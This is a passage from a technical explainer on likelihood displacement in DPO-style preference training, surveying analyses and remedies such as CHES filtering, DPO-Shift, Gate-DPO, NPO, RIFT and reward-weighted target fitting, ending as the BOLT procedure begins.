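"Never" expresses stronger disagreement than "No", so moving away from "Never" also moves the model towards agreement. In these invented numbers, the loss falls because "No" goes from 5 to 17 times as probable as "Never", but most of the probability ends up on "Yes".

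In a real model the unembeddings learn too. Razin and colleagues analyse very small training steps and treat each hidden embedding as a parameter that training can adjust directly, a common simplification. In their model the preferred token's log-probability grows at a rate proportional to

(1 − p_w + p_l) · ‖h‖² + (W_w − Σ p_z W_z) · (W_w − W_l)

The first term is the earlier free-logit result multiplied by the squared length of h, and is never negative. The second comes from the change in h, and tends to be negative when the two unembeddings are similar or when other likely tokens lie in the direction W_w − W_l. Displacement occurs when the second term is negative and outweighs the first. Unembeddings are known to encode meaning along consistent directions, which may be why a token with the opposite meaning can become more likely.

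If h stays fixed, the second term disappears and the preferred token can't lose probability. Ren and Sutherland's proof of the squeezing effect covers exactly this case, so Razin and colleagues conclude that squeezing doesn't fully explain displacement.

### Gradient entanglement

A more general condition doesn't depend on how the network is built. Write g_w and g_l for the gradients of the preferred and rejected log-probabilities with respect to all the model's parameters. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, show that a small DPO step changes the two log-probabilities by approximately

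Δ log π(y_w) ≈ C · (‖g_w‖² − g_w · g_l)

Δ log π(y_l) ≈ C · (g_w · g_l − ‖g_l‖²)

where C is a positive number that includes the step size. The gap between them grows by C · ‖g_w − g_l‖², which can't be negative. But each change depends on the other output's gradient, an effect that Yuan and colleagues call gradient entanglement. The preferred output loses probability when g_w · g_l is greater than ‖g_w‖². These figures, in units of C, show the possible outcomes:

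| Length of g_w | Length of g_l | Cosine of the angle between them | Preferred | Rejected | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.3 | +0.4 | −3.4 | +3.8 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.8 | −0.6 | −2.4 | +1.8 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.8 | +2.4 | +0.6 | +1.8 |

So displacement happens only when the preferred and rejected gradients point in similar directions and the rejected one is longer. Yuan and colleagues often found the rejected gradient to be longer. If the preferred gradient is longer instead, as in the last row, the rejected output becomes more probable, which is a problem if the aim is to stop a model from producing it.

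The condition extends to other losses based on the gap between the two outputs. If the update multiplies g_w by d_w and g_l by d_l, the preferred output becomes less likely when g_w · g_l exceeds (d_w/d_l) · ‖g_w‖². DPO has d_w = d_l, and several of its successors counter displacement by making d_w larger.

The embedding account is the same condition worked out for a particular model. Razin and colleagues start from the inner product of g_w with g_w − g_l and write it in terms of embeddings. The gradient version is more general, but the embedding version indicates which tokens will gain probability.

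Yuan and colleagues also asked which parts of an output make the gradients similar. They fine-tuned GPT-2 small to label the sentiment of tweets, then ran DPO with the correct label preferred and the opposite one rejected. With a one-word answer ("Positive" over "Negative"), the preferred answer's log-probability rose. When both answers continued with the word "sentiment", the preferred answer's log-probability fell, and it fell further when both continued with "sentiment based on my judgement". The gradients for "positive" and "negative" pointed in opposing directions, while those for the shared words were much more alike, sometimes almost identical.

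Words that appear in both answers can make the preferred one less likely. Suppose the word "sentiment" has a probability of 0.9 after "Positive" in the preferred answer and 0.8 after "Negative" in the rejected one. The upward push on its logit is 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, and the downward push is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. If both act on the same parameters, the net effect makes "sentiment" less likely in both answers, and each additional shared word can lower the preferred answer's probability further.

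The experiment supports the ordering the theory predicts, but not the exact threshold. The preferred answers with shared endings lost probability even though the measured gradients did not meet the condition for a fall. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the small-step approximation was too loose.

The one-word result also differs from that of Razin and colleagues, who found that one-token answers lost probability. The two experiments used different models, tokens and amounts of data, and the embedding formula is consistent with either outcome.

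### Finding the pairs responsible

Computing two full gradients for every pair in a dataset is expensive. Razin and colleagues derived a cheaper measure, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score, which needs only one pass of the data through the model. Let H_w be the sum of the hidden embeddings at all positions in the preferred output, and H_l the same sum for the rejected output. Then

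CHES(y_w, y_l) = H_w · H_l − ‖H_w‖²

This score has the same form as the entanglement condition, with summed embeddings in place of gradients. In the exact expression for long outputs, every pair of positions has a coefficient between −2 and 2. Razin and colleagues found that these coefficients are mostly positive in practice and set them all to one. A higher score predicts more displacement.

They tested the score on two general preference datasets, UltraFeedback and AlpacaFarm. For each model they selected five sets of 512 pairs, from the lowest scores to the highest, and ran DPO on each set separately. On UltraFeedback, training on higher-scoring sets always produced larger falls in the log-probability of the preferred outputs, while training on low-scoring sets raised it. Two other measures of similarity did not predict displacement: edit distance, which is the number of changes needed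 to turn one text into the other, and the inner product of the two final hidden embeddings. Edit distance probably fails because the model can represent two outputs similarly even when they share few words, as it might with two differently worded refusals.

Output length may explain part of CHES's success. The rejected output was often the longer one in high-scoring pairs, because nearly all inner products between hidden embeddings are positive and a longer output adds more of these positive terms to H_w · H_l. Razin and colleagues therefore filtered data with a normalised version, which averages the embeddings over each output's tokens instead of summing them.

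### Training to refuse that reduced refusals

Razin and colleagues then looked for displacement in safety training meant solely to make models refuse more often. They had Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused most unsafe requests, each generate two answers to every unsafe prompt in the SORRY-Bench benchmark. A judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or a non-refusal, and refusals counted as preferred. When both answers had the same label, a reward model chose between them.

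After DPO, Gemma's refusal rate on the training prompts dropped from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%. The rates on held-out prompts dropped by similar amounts. For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals, so training lowered the probability of one refusal in favour of another, as in the "Never" and "No" example. The models wrote these answers themselves, so on-policy data does not prevent displacement when the two outputs are alike.

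Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest normalised CHES scores prevented the drop. Adding a supervised term to the loss, which directly rewards a higher probability for the preferred output, also prevented it. Filtering raised refusal rates more, however. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well, but refusal rates fell again when more were kept.

The filter mostly removed pairs in which both answers were refusals or both were not. Razin and colleagues don't report a comparison with keeping only the pairs that contain one of each, so it is unclear how much the score adds to the labels in this case. The score would be more useful for data without such clear categories, and Razin and colleagues leave open whether it improves general instruction following. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) argues that similar pairs, which the filter discards, may still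 contain useful local information, even if they are unsuitable for a loss based on the gap.

### Effects between training pairs

A pair's preferred output can also become less likely because of other pairs in the dataset. For one-token outputs, Razin and colleagues calculate how a second pair, from a different prompt, affects the preferred token of the first. If the hidden embeddings of the two prompts have a positive inner product, as those in their data almost always did, the second pair lowers that token's probability in two situations. One is when the second pair rejects the token that the first prefers. The other can occur without such a conflict, for example when the first pair prefers "No" to "Never" and the second prefers "Yes" to "Sure". The second pair makes "Yes" more likely on both prompts, and "No" becomes less likely on the first prompt if "Yes" was already more likely there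 than "Sure".

Kim and colleagues observed something similar with full-length outputs. They prove that a DPO step raises an output's probability if its win rate in the data is higher than the win rate implied by the policy, and lowers it if the reverse is true. At the start of training, the implied win rate of each output in a pair is 50%, so a preferred output that has won its only comparison should become more likely. This happened when they took one step on a single pair. An answer similar in meaning also became more likely, while the probabilities of unrelated answers hardly changed. But when they took one step on a whole batch of pairs, many of the preferred outputs became less likely. Their theorem leaves out how updating one output affects another, and they attribute these drops to similarities in meaning between the outputs.

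Examining a single training step can also miss a later drop in the preferred output's probability. In a run shown in *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025), the preferred output's log-probability rose slowly before it declined, while the rejected output's fell throughout.

Kim and colleagues recommend improving the preferred outputs, arguing that DPO learns only from outputs in the data. They generated 16 new answers to each prompt with an 8-billion-parameter model, then used a reward model to pick the best answer from these and the original preferred one. After two rounds, the trained model beat ordinary DPO on 58.6% of prompts. However, they used the same reward model to select the training data and judge the comparison, and accuracy on IFEval, a test of following instructions, fell from 76% to 69%. They also didn't track the preferred outputs' probabilities, so the experiment doesn't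 show that better preferred outputs reduce displacement.

### When a fall does no harm

A label of "preferred" means only that an output beat one other output. If annotators compare C with D in the example, C wins. But a policy that matches the target at β = 0.5 or 0.1 makes C less likely than it was at the start, because B is even better.

Whether the preferred output should become more likely also depends on where the outputs come from. Yuan and colleagues point out that the answer is unclear when both outputs in a pair are sampled from a model still in training. When the preferred outputs are human demonstrations or come from a much stronger model, they should at least not become less likely.

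The harm from displacement also depends on the task. An open-ended question has many good answers, so probability lost by one can easily shift to another. DPO's success in general instruction following suggests to Razin and colleagues that displacement is often benign there. In mathematics, where few answers are correct, they expect almost any displacement to be harmful, and they cite several papers in which DPO lowered scores on mathematics and reasoning tests.

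You cannot tell harmful changes from harmless ones by how far the preferred output's log-probability falls, because Llama's harmless switch from "Yes" to "yes" produced a larger fall than most of the harmful ones. The damage in the refusal experiment was visible because refusals are easy to recognise in the model's output.

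## Limiting the push on rejected outputs

A training step on a pair moves the parameters in the direction d_w · g_w − d_l · g_l, where g_w and g_l are the gradients from the previous section, and d_w and d_l set the strength of the pull toward the preferred output and the push away from the rejected one. In DPO both coefficients equal c = β · σ(−β(q_w − q_l)), where q = log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) is an output's log-ratio to the reference model. Unlike filtering pairs by CHES score, the remedies below leave the data unchanged and modify the coefficients or, in one case, the optimiser.

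### Pulling harder on the preferred output

The simplest change adds a supervised term, −λ log π(y_w), to the DPO loss, which raises d_w from c to c + λ. For the pair from the previous section, whose gradients have lengths 1 and 2 and a cosine of 0.8, the preferred output gains probability only if d_w is more than 1.6 times d_l. At β = 0.1, c starts at 0.05, so any λ above 0.03 is enough. But c shrinks as the gap widens, while λ stays fixed. With λ = 0.04, d_w exceeds 2.5 times d_l once c falls below about 0.027, and the rejected output then gains probability too because it resembles the preferred one.

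Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) observed such joint rises with CPO, a loss that contains a supervised term, in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics Beyond Likelihood Displacement*. In *As Simple as Fine-Tuning*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) also mention that although supervised terms prevent collapse on mathematical data, methods that use them do poorly on several chat and question-answering benchmarks.

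Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues (2024), in *Smaug*, apply the extra pull only after the preferred output has lost probability. Their loss, DPO-Positive (DPOP), is

L = −log σ(β(q_w − q_l − λ · max(0, −q_w)))

DPOP's penalty is zero when the preferred output is at least as probable as under the reference model, and the loss is then ordinary DPO. Below that level, d_w becomes (1 + λ)c and d_l stays at c. The penalty also reduces the quantity inside σ, which makes c larger, so the push on the rejected output is stronger than in DPO. DPOP therefore protects the preferred output but does not limit how far the rejected output's probability falls.

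DPO-Shift, from Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, changes the balance from the other side. It multiplies the rejected log-ratio by a number f between 0 and 1:

L = −log σ(β(q_w − f · q_l))

With d_l = f · c, Yang and colleagues prove that, after one step, the preferred output's log-probability differs from its value under DPO by an amount proportional to (1 − f) · (g_w · g_l). A smoothed measure of how often the model ranks pairs correctly differs by an amount proportional to (1 − f) · (g_w · g_l − ‖g_l‖²). On the UltraFeedback test pairs, with a fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, the first difference was positive for 71.4% of pairs and the second was negative for 81.7%. A smaller f therefore usually raises the preferred output's log-probability relative to DPO but lowers the ranking measure.

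In one pair in the dataset, both answers are "Female." DPO's two updates cancel exactly on such a pair, while DPO-Shift leaves a net upward push of (1 − f)c. When f is above 1, the net push lowers the probability of wording the two answers share, and a run with f = 1.05 soon produced unreadable text.

The scores below are from MT-Bench, in which a judge model grades answers out of 10.

| f | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2-7B |
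|---|---|---|
| 1 (plain DPO) | 6.51 | 6.88 |
| 0.95 | 6.44 | 6.88 |
| 0.9 | 6.74 | 6.73 |
| 0.8 | 6.73 | 6.87 |
| 0.65 | 6.31 | 6.49 |
| 0.5 | 6.12 | 6.15 |

Scores are clearly worse only when f is small. Between 0.8 and 1 they go up and down without a pattern. The effect on probabilities is much larger. With f = 0.95, Llama's perplexity on preferred test answers was 4.5 (a typical token probability of 22%), compared with 19.0 (5%) after DPO. This shows that displacement shrank, but not that the model's own answers improved.

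### Easing the push as the rejected output becomes unlikely

DPO-Shift treats all pairs alike, although the squeezing effect is worst for outputs that are already improbable. Gate-DPO, from Mouiche and Bahi, multiplies the rejected log-ratio by a gate that depends on the output's current probability:

γ = σ(50 · (s − s₀))

One version sets s to the geometric mean of the rejected output's token probabilities and the threshold s₀ to 0.10. The gate is then 0.99 at s = 0.20, 0.50 at the threshold and 0.08 at s = 0.05. Another version sets s to the 10th percentile of the token probabilities and s₀ to 0.005, to detect a few very unlikely tokens that an average would miss. Training treats γ as a constant when computing gradients, so d_l becomes γ · c.

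The gate also indirectly prolongs the pull on the preferred output, because it shrinks the gap inside σ and so slows the decline of c. Early in the training of Pythia-410M, the average c fell by about 25% with gating and by 44% without it.

The table compares the plain DPO run described earlier with other methods on the same model and the Anthropic-HH data. The figures are changes in log-probability, such as the gain of 5.85 for the most likely tokens in the DPO run.

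| Method | Preferred | Rejected | Unrelated texts | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −11.90 | −26.35 | −27.55 | +14.45 |
| DPO-Shift | −10.60 | −25.40 | −25.07 | +14.81 |
| IPO | −0.95 | −9.43 | −7.82 | +8.48 |
| Cal-DPO | +1.03 | −6.74 | −3.02 | +7.77 |
| Gate-DPO, geometric mean | +1.17 | −7.31 | −1.42 | +8.48 |
| Gate-DPO, 10th percentile | +1.30 | −7.60 | −3.86 | +8.90 |

Gating removed the displacement but also made the gap smaller. Two losses without a gate, IPO and Cal-DPO, came close to this result. IPO replaces DPO's loss with (q_w − q_l − 1/(2β))², while Cal-DPO keeps DPO's loss and adds (q_w − 1/(2β))² + (q_l + 1/(2β))². The table is therefore good evidence for limiting the push, but weaker evidence for this particular gate.

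It is also unclear how much it helps that the gate singles out unlikely outputs. The percentile gate can't fall below 0.44 and averaged between 0.58 and 0.69 during training, so the natural comparison would be a constant coefficient of about 0.65. But the DPO-Shift run used a coefficient that changed during training.

Mouiche and Bahi tested four models on two datasets. Under DPO, the preferred output's change ranged from −11.90 to +1.13, and with gating it was positive in all eight cases. Judge models preferred the gated models in 52% to 69% of comparisons, but this is thin evidence on answer quality, because each comparison used only 30 prompts and outputs from both methods often became repetitive at this training budget. Gating can also undo the suppression of rejected outputs, which is a real drawback for a developer who wants to remove a harmful behaviour. On LLaMA-7B, DPO lowered the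 rejected outputs by 0.88, while the percentile gate let them rise by 0.08.

### Replacing the logarithm

Researchers also met the unfading push of a plain negative weight in unlearning, where the aim is to remove particular training material from a finished model. The obvious method, gradient ascent, lowers log π of the unwanted text with a constant coefficient. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, instead kept only the rejected half of DPO:

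L = −(2/β) · log σ(−β · q)

Negative preference optimization (NPO) multiplies the gradient-ascent push by 2u/(1 + u), where u = (π/π_ref)^β. This coefficient starts at 1, which matches gradient ascent, and shrinks as the text becomes less likely. In a simplified model, Zhang, Lin and colleagues proved that parameters drift linearly with the number of steps under gradient ascent but only logarithmically under NPO. They also reported reasonable results when unlearning half of the training data, while earlier methods struggled to unlearn a tenth.

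RIFT, from Liu and colleagues, handles outputs with positive and negative rewards. Its loss is the usual −r · log π for positive rewards and −r · π for negative ones. The loss for a negative-reward output therefore stays between 0 and |r|, and the push on its logit is |r| · π(1 − π), which vanishes as π approaches zero.

The bidirectional negative feedback (BNF) loss from Mao and colleagues works on each token. For a token in a rejected output that has become less likely than under the reference model, the push on its logit has size

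p · (1 − p_ref)/p_ref

This equals 1 − p_ref at the start and falls linearly to zero as p does. For a token in a preferred output, the pull also weakens as p rises, hence the name. The loss needs a reference model but no pairs or temperature.

Three pushes on answer D in the four-answer example show how the losses differ. The step size is 1, and the negative reward for RIFT is −1.

| Loss for D | A | B | C | D | Average reward |
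|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Plain negative weight | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.0005 | 0.09 |
| NPO, β = 1 | 0.78 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.19 |
| BNF | 0.76 | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.007 | 0.21 |
| RIFT | 0.62 | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.041 | 0.29 |

All of these methods still move probability to the worthless answer A. NPO and BNF start with the same push as the plain method and only weaken it in later steps. RIFT does little harm here mainly because its push starts at a twentieth of the strength.

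Ren and Sutherland measured log-probabilities of about −130 for typical answers, or a probability of around 10⁻⁵⁶. The linear loss multiplies its push by this probability, so the push on a whole output would be practically zero. The loss can only have an effect if it acts on single tokens or on an average over them.

Liu and colleagues sampled eight answers to each of 3,000 MATH problems and assigned a reward of +1 to correct answers and −0.2 to incorrect ones. They compared RIFT with DPO and with rejection sampling fine-tuning, which trains only on the correct samples. The table shows average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks.

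| Model | Before training | Correct samples only | DPO | RIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 22.5% | 25.6% | 31.0% | 37.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 29.0% | 45.8% | 40.7% | 48.7% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 29.5% | 42.4% | 41.6% | 44.3% |

RIFT also used about 20 GB of memory on the smallest model, compared with 43 GB for DPO, since it needs no reference model. The accuracy gains are hard to attribute to the negative term, because the runs on correct samples used a learning rate five times as high and different training software. Average accuracy also stayed between 36.8% and 37.5% with negative rewards of −0.2, −0.5 and −0.8, as one would expect if the negative term contributed little.

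For BNF, Mao and colleagues report chat results on a par with the best alternatives and smaller losses on reasoning tests. On Wild-Bench, their Gemma-2-9B model had an Elo rating of 1186, a narrow lead over the DPO and SimPO versions, which each had 1181. They argue that DPO fails in mathematics because the paired answers are often nearly identical. If "3 + 5 = 8" and "3 + 5 = 7" differ in one token, with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.05, the model already prefers the right answer by sixteen to one, but the log-probability gap is only 2.8. At β = 0.1, and if the reference model assigned both the same probability, DPO's coefficient would still be 86% of its initial value, so the push on the wrong answer would have hardly weakened.

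### Separating the two updates

BNF gives each output its own loss. Chen and colleagues call such losses disentangled, in contrast to DPO and others that depend on the gap. One example is DIL-BCE, whose coefficients are d_w = σ(−q_w) for the chosen output and d_l = σ(q_l) for the rejected one. The rejected coefficient equals π/(π + π_ref), which is half of NPO's at β = 1.

Separate losses don't remove the overlap between gradients, so Chen and colleagues ask which coefficients avoid displacement. When the gradients have a positive cosine, a small step leaves the preferred output no less likely and the rejected one no more likely if

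cos · ‖g_l‖/‖g_w‖ ≤ d_w/d_l ≤ (1/cos) · ‖g_l‖/‖g_w‖

This range is called the disentanglement band. For gradients of lengths 1 and 2, it runs from 0.6 to 6.7 when the cosine between them is 0.3, but only from 1.6 to 2.5 when the cosine is 0.8. DPO's ratio of 1 is within the band in the first case and below it in the second.

The remedy, reward calibration, rescales both coefficients so that their ratio equals ‖g_l‖/‖g_w‖, the middle of the band on a logarithmic scale. For the pair with a cosine of 0.8, it multiplies d_w by √2 and divides d_l by √2. In the units of the previous section, the preferred output then gains 0.28 instead of losing 0.6, and the rejected output loses 0.57 instead of 2.4. The gap between the two outputs grows less than half as fast. To save compute, the method estimates gradient lengths from the output layer alone and smooths them over steps. Training Mistral-7B took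 11.4 hours with calibration and 11 without it.

The table shows average scores on six benchmarks for Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B.

| Loss | Mistral, original | Mistral, calibrated | Qwen, original | Qwen, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 24.26 | 36.44 | 44.80 | 45.28 |
| SimPO | 36.36 | 36.37 | 45.52 | 45.78 |
| CPO | 35.86 | 36.25 | 45.30 | 45.31 |
| DIL-BCE | 36.39 | 36.34 | 43.72 | 45.05 |
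| DDRO | 16.53 | 36.34 | 45.25 | 45.20 |

The two large gains came from fixing failed runs. Uncalibrated DDRO scored zero on both mathematics tests, and calibration raised it only to the level SimPO reached without it. DDRO is itself a disentangled loss, so separating the two updates was not enough to prevent failure. The band also describes only one small step on one pair and does not account for effects between pairs.

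### Changing the optimiser

Sharpness-aware minimisation leaves the loss as it is and computes the gradient somewhere else. It first takes a trial step of fixed length κ in the direction that *increases* the loss, then applies the gradient from that point to the original parameters:

θ ← θ − η · ∇L(θ + κ · ∇L(θ)/‖∇L(θ)‖)

Using a trial step favours regions where the loss is flat. Luo and colleagues trace squeezing to prediction errors that grow along directions of high curvature. They restrict the trial step to the output layer, so it adds negligible computation. They report consistent improvements over DPO on Pythia-2.8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2B-IT, and the method also works with other losses.

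In a single push on D, the loss is log p_D, so the trial step makes D more likely. With κ = 1 in the space of the four logits, the trial step raises D's probability to 0.15 and lowers A's from 0.60 to 0.47. The gradient at that point lowers D's logit by 0.85 instead of 0.95 and raises A's by 0.47 instead of 0.60. A's probability is then 0.68, compared with 0.71 after an ordinary push. Less probability moves to A, but the next push is about as strong as this one.

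### Clipping limits in reinforcement learning

In group-based training, a policy usually makes several updates on one batch of samples. Each token has a ratio ρ, its current probability divided by its probability when the model generated the sample. GRPO and its variant DAPO use ρ to limit the push. With DAPO's usual lower limit, a token in an incorrect output receives no further push once its probability has dropped by 20%. CISPO, another variant, multiplies the update by ρ, kept within limits, and never cuts the update off.

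*DISPO* (Karaman, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) sets those limits separately for correct and incorrect outputs. It restricts ρ, the weight on a token's update, to between 0.8 and 11 in correct outputs. In incorrect ones, the range is 0 to 101, which in effect sets no upper limit.

The lower limit of 0 on the weight ρ matters most for suppression, because it lets a token in an incorrect output receive half the push once it has lost half its probability. Since ρ · ∇ log π is the gradient of π divided by a constant, this weight turns the logarithm into the same linear function that RIFT uses. When Karaman and colleagues raised the lower limit to 1, tokens whose probability was already falling kept receiving the full push. Qwen3-14B-Base's accuracy soon collapsed, and the length of its answers shrank towards zero.

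Too little push was just as damaging. When they capped the weight at 1 for tokens in incorrect outputs that had become *more* likely, the model began to repeat itself, its answers grew very long, and accuracy collapsed again. They attribute this to the small gradient of a likely token. Because 1 − p is small, the model can't unlearn the token without the extra weight. Reducing all negative updates uniformly would therefore weaken the push where it is needed.

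On the AIME 2024 competition problems, DISPO brought Qwen3-14B-Base to 61.0%, against 55.4% for CISPO and 50.2% for DAPO. DISPO's advantage over CISPO comes from how it treats correct outputs, because Karaman and colleagues ran CISPO with limits of 0 and 101 for all outputs, the same limits DISPO uses for incorrect ones. The relevant evidence for limiting the push on incorrect outputs is the collapses, which come from one model. DISPO also requires tuning four limits.

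### A sweep of negative weights on image models

Few experiments vary how strongly training suppresses rejected outputs over a wide range while holding everything else fixed. *FlowCPO* (Han, Liao and colleagues, 2026) does this with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an image generator. The model learns a velocity field that carries random noise to an image, and training minimises the squared error between predicted and correct velocities.

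The loss includes the error on rejected images, multiplied by a weight w. A negative w is repulsive because it rewards large errors on these images, much as a negative coefficient does in text. When w is positive, the loss uses a mirrored prediction, 1.5 · v_old − 0.5 · v, where v is the model's velocity and v_old is the velocity from a slowly updated copy of the model. Fitting the mirrored prediction to a rejected image moves v a finite distance to the opposite side of v_old. GenEval measures whether an image contains what the prompt asked for, and ImageReward estimates human approval. Both columns use moderate guidance, which strengthens the prompt's influence.

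| Weight w | GenEval | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (preferred images only) | 0.72 | 1.03 |
| −0.1 | 0.77 | 1.07 |
| −1 | 0.70 | −0.28 |
| −10 | diverged | diverged |
| +0.1 | 0.78 | 1.04 |
| +1 | 0.84 | 1.01 |
| +10 | diverged | diverged |

A mild repulsion helped slightly, but a weight of −1 did serious harm. The harm was greater without guidance, where GenEval fell from 0.59 to 0.25. The attractive term worked at ten times the weight and gave the best GenEval score. But it diverged at +10 even though its loss can't fall below zero, and Han and colleagues conclude that a nonnegative loss alone does not guarantee stable training.

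The numbers from image models don't apply directly to text. The gradient of a squared error grows with distance, so an image model is pushed away from a rejected output more strongly the further it moves. With a softmax, the push on a logit never exceeds the weight on the rejected output's loss.

### Which remedies let training stop

If training continued forever on a single labelled pair, a plain negative weight would lower the rejected log-probability by a roughly constant amount per step. Under DPO, the coefficient c shrinks as the log-probability gap grows, and each doubling of the number of steps eventually widens the gap by about 0.69/β, or 6.9 units at β = 0.1. DPOP, DPO-Shift and Gate-DPO keep this slow growth but change how much of it comes from each output, and Gate-DPO's gate never closes completely. NPO has the same rate as DPO. Under RIFT and BNF, a token's log-probability falls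 by only about 0.69 units per doubling, but the fall never ends because their losses are lowest at a probability of zero. Reward calibration and sharpness-aware minimisation have the same end point as the loss they modify. Clipping in DAPO stops the push only until the next batch, when every ratio returns to 1.

Slowing the drift may be enough in practice, since Yang et al. and Chen et al. both train for a single pass through the data. In that case, the method depends on the length of training.

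Only losses with a numerical target have a finite stopping point. FlowCPO's mirrored prediction has one relative to v_old, but v_old follows the model. IPO stops when q_w − q_l reaches 1/(2β), but it fixes only the difference, so the probabilities of both outputs can still fall. Cal-DPO's added terms give each output its own level. At β = 0.5 they pull B towards 0.68 and D towards 0.018, which happen to be almost exactly the values in the target distribution for this example. Cal-DPO uses the same two levels for every pair, whatever the rewards, so if the labelled pair were C over D, the same terms would pull C towards 0.27, although its target probability is 0.098.

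## Building a target from rewards and fitting it to stored outputs

If each output has a numerical reward, a developer can replace Cal-DPO's fixed levels with a separate target probability for each output.

### Choosing the target

For the four answers at β = 0.5, the formula for π* works out as follows, with Z as the total of the products.

| Answer | Reference | Reward | exp(r/0.5) | Product | Target |
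|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.600 | 0.22 |
| B | 0.25 | 1 | 7.39 | 1.847 | 0.67 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.5 | 2.72 | 0.272 | 0.10 |
| D | 0.05 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.050 | 0.02 |
| Total | 1 | | | 2.769 | 1 |

The formula uses only the ratio r/β, so the effect of a temperature depends on the scale of the rewards. Multiplying every reward in the example by five at β = 0.5 gives the same target as the original rewards at β = 0.1, with 0.997 on B. Du and colleagues illustrate their method with two answers that score 100 and 99. At β = 1 and equal reference probabilities, the target gives the first answer 73%. If the judge had scored the same answers 1.00 and 0.99, the split would be almost even.

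*Target Policy Optimization* (2026) standardises the scores within each group of outputs, which largely removes the need to tune the temperature. As with GRPO's advantages, standardising strengthens the tilt for prompts whose outputs are nearly all correct or nearly all incorrect.

A low temperature also magnifies the effect of reward errors. Shu, Wei and colleagues (2026) prove in *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* that if every reward is off by at most ε, no output's target probability changes by more than a factor of exp(2ε/β), where β is the temperature. With errors of up to 0.05, this bound is about 1.2 at β = 0.5 and 2.7 at β = 0.1.

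As β approaches zero with 0/1 rewards, the target approaches the reference model restricted to correct outputs. Some developers drop the KL penalty, and *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) cites four works that report better performance without it. Without the penalty, the objective doesn't determine how to divide probability among equally good outputs. *Alignment as Distribution Learning*, by Yun, Kim and colleagues, argues that the usual objective, a reward with a penalty attached, lacks theoretical justification and favours degenerate, deterministic solutions. It proposes learning a target language model directly from the preference pairs.

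The remaining choice is the reference model. *Listwise Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that recent papers use the same reward-based form with different reference policies. Shu and colleagues use the frozen starting model, while *Target Policy Optimization* uses a snapshot of the policy from when it generated the samples. If the reference is updated between rounds, the effect of the reward weighting compounds. For example, if a model matches the target at β = 1, becomes the new reference, and is then trained to match the new target at β = 1, the result is exactly the target for β = 0.5 relative to the original reference.

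### What weighted training fits

Weighted supervised fine-tuning needs a source of outputs, q, and a nonnegative weight w(y) for each output. Its loss is the average of −w(y) · log π(y) over outputs drawn from q. Shu and colleagues show that this equals

w̄ · KL(π̃ ‖ π) + constant, where π̃(y) = q(y) · w(y) / w̄

and w̄ is the average weight for the prompt. So training fits, in forward KL, the distribution proportional to sampler times weight. Two runs with the same rewards and the same loss formula can have different targets because their samples or weights differ.

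If the reference model generates the outputs, the product equals π* only when the weights are proportional to exp(r/β). Any other weighting fits a different distribution, π̃, even with unlimited data and perfect optimisation. The objective J is lower at π̃ than at π* by β · KL(π̃ ‖ π*), which follows from the identity given earlier. The table applies this result to the four answers at β = 0.5.

| Weight on reference samples | A | B | C | D | Average reward | Shortfall in J |
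|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| exp(r/β)/Z | 0.22 | 0.67 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.72 | 0 |
| The reward itself | 0 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0 | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| 1 if the reward is 1, otherwise 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| 1 for every output | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.21 |

Keeping only the successes scores hardly better on J than leaving the model untrained. It scores badly only because J penalizes moving away from the reference, and it earns the highest average reward. A developer who set β = 0.5 for convenience may not care about the shortfall. At β = 0.1, the same rule falls only 0.0003 short of the best J, because the target itself puts nearly all its probability on B. Raw-reward weights then fall 0.05 short, because they fit the same distribution whatever β is and still leave a probability of 0.17 on C.

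When the outputs come from some other sampler q, the weights need a correction:

w(y) ∝ (π_ref(y)/q(y)) · exp(r(y)/β)

Shu and colleagues call this the target matching law. Without the factor π_ref/q, training fits q(y) · exp(r(y)/β), which anchors the target to q. Removing long or repetitive outputs from the stored set also changes the target, because it changes q.

Lin, Zou and colleagues (2026) needed this correction in *Learning When to Think*, which trains a vision-language model to answer easy questions directly and reason at length about hard ones. A direct model supplied the short answers and a reasoning model supplied the long ones. The anchor was an even mixture of the two models, but 70% of the stored outputs were short, so each short answer gets an extra factor of 0.5/0.7 = 0.714 and each long one gets 0.5/0.3 = 1.667. These constants approximate the exact correction, which requires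 the probability of every output under both models. The approximation works because each model is very unlikely to produce the other's kind of answer. The logarithms of the exact and approximate corrections had a correlation of 0.99.

Even with the right weights, weighted training can favour the worse of two imperfect policies, because it reduces the forward KL while the shortfall in J depends on the reverse KL. Of the two imperfect policies compared in the first section, the one that gives the worthless D a probability of 0.30 has the lower forward KL, but its shortfall is 0.31, compared with 0.15 for the policy that almost always answers B. Mu, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove in *DRIFT* that the two distances nearly agree close to the target, where their difference is at most proportional to the cube of the remaining gap in probability. A low training loss is therefore a less reliable sign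 of a small shortfall when the model is still far from the target.

### BOLT step by step

Shu and colleagues turn the reference-sampled case into a procedure called BOLT (Boltzmann-Targeted SFT):

1. Freeze the starting model as the reference.
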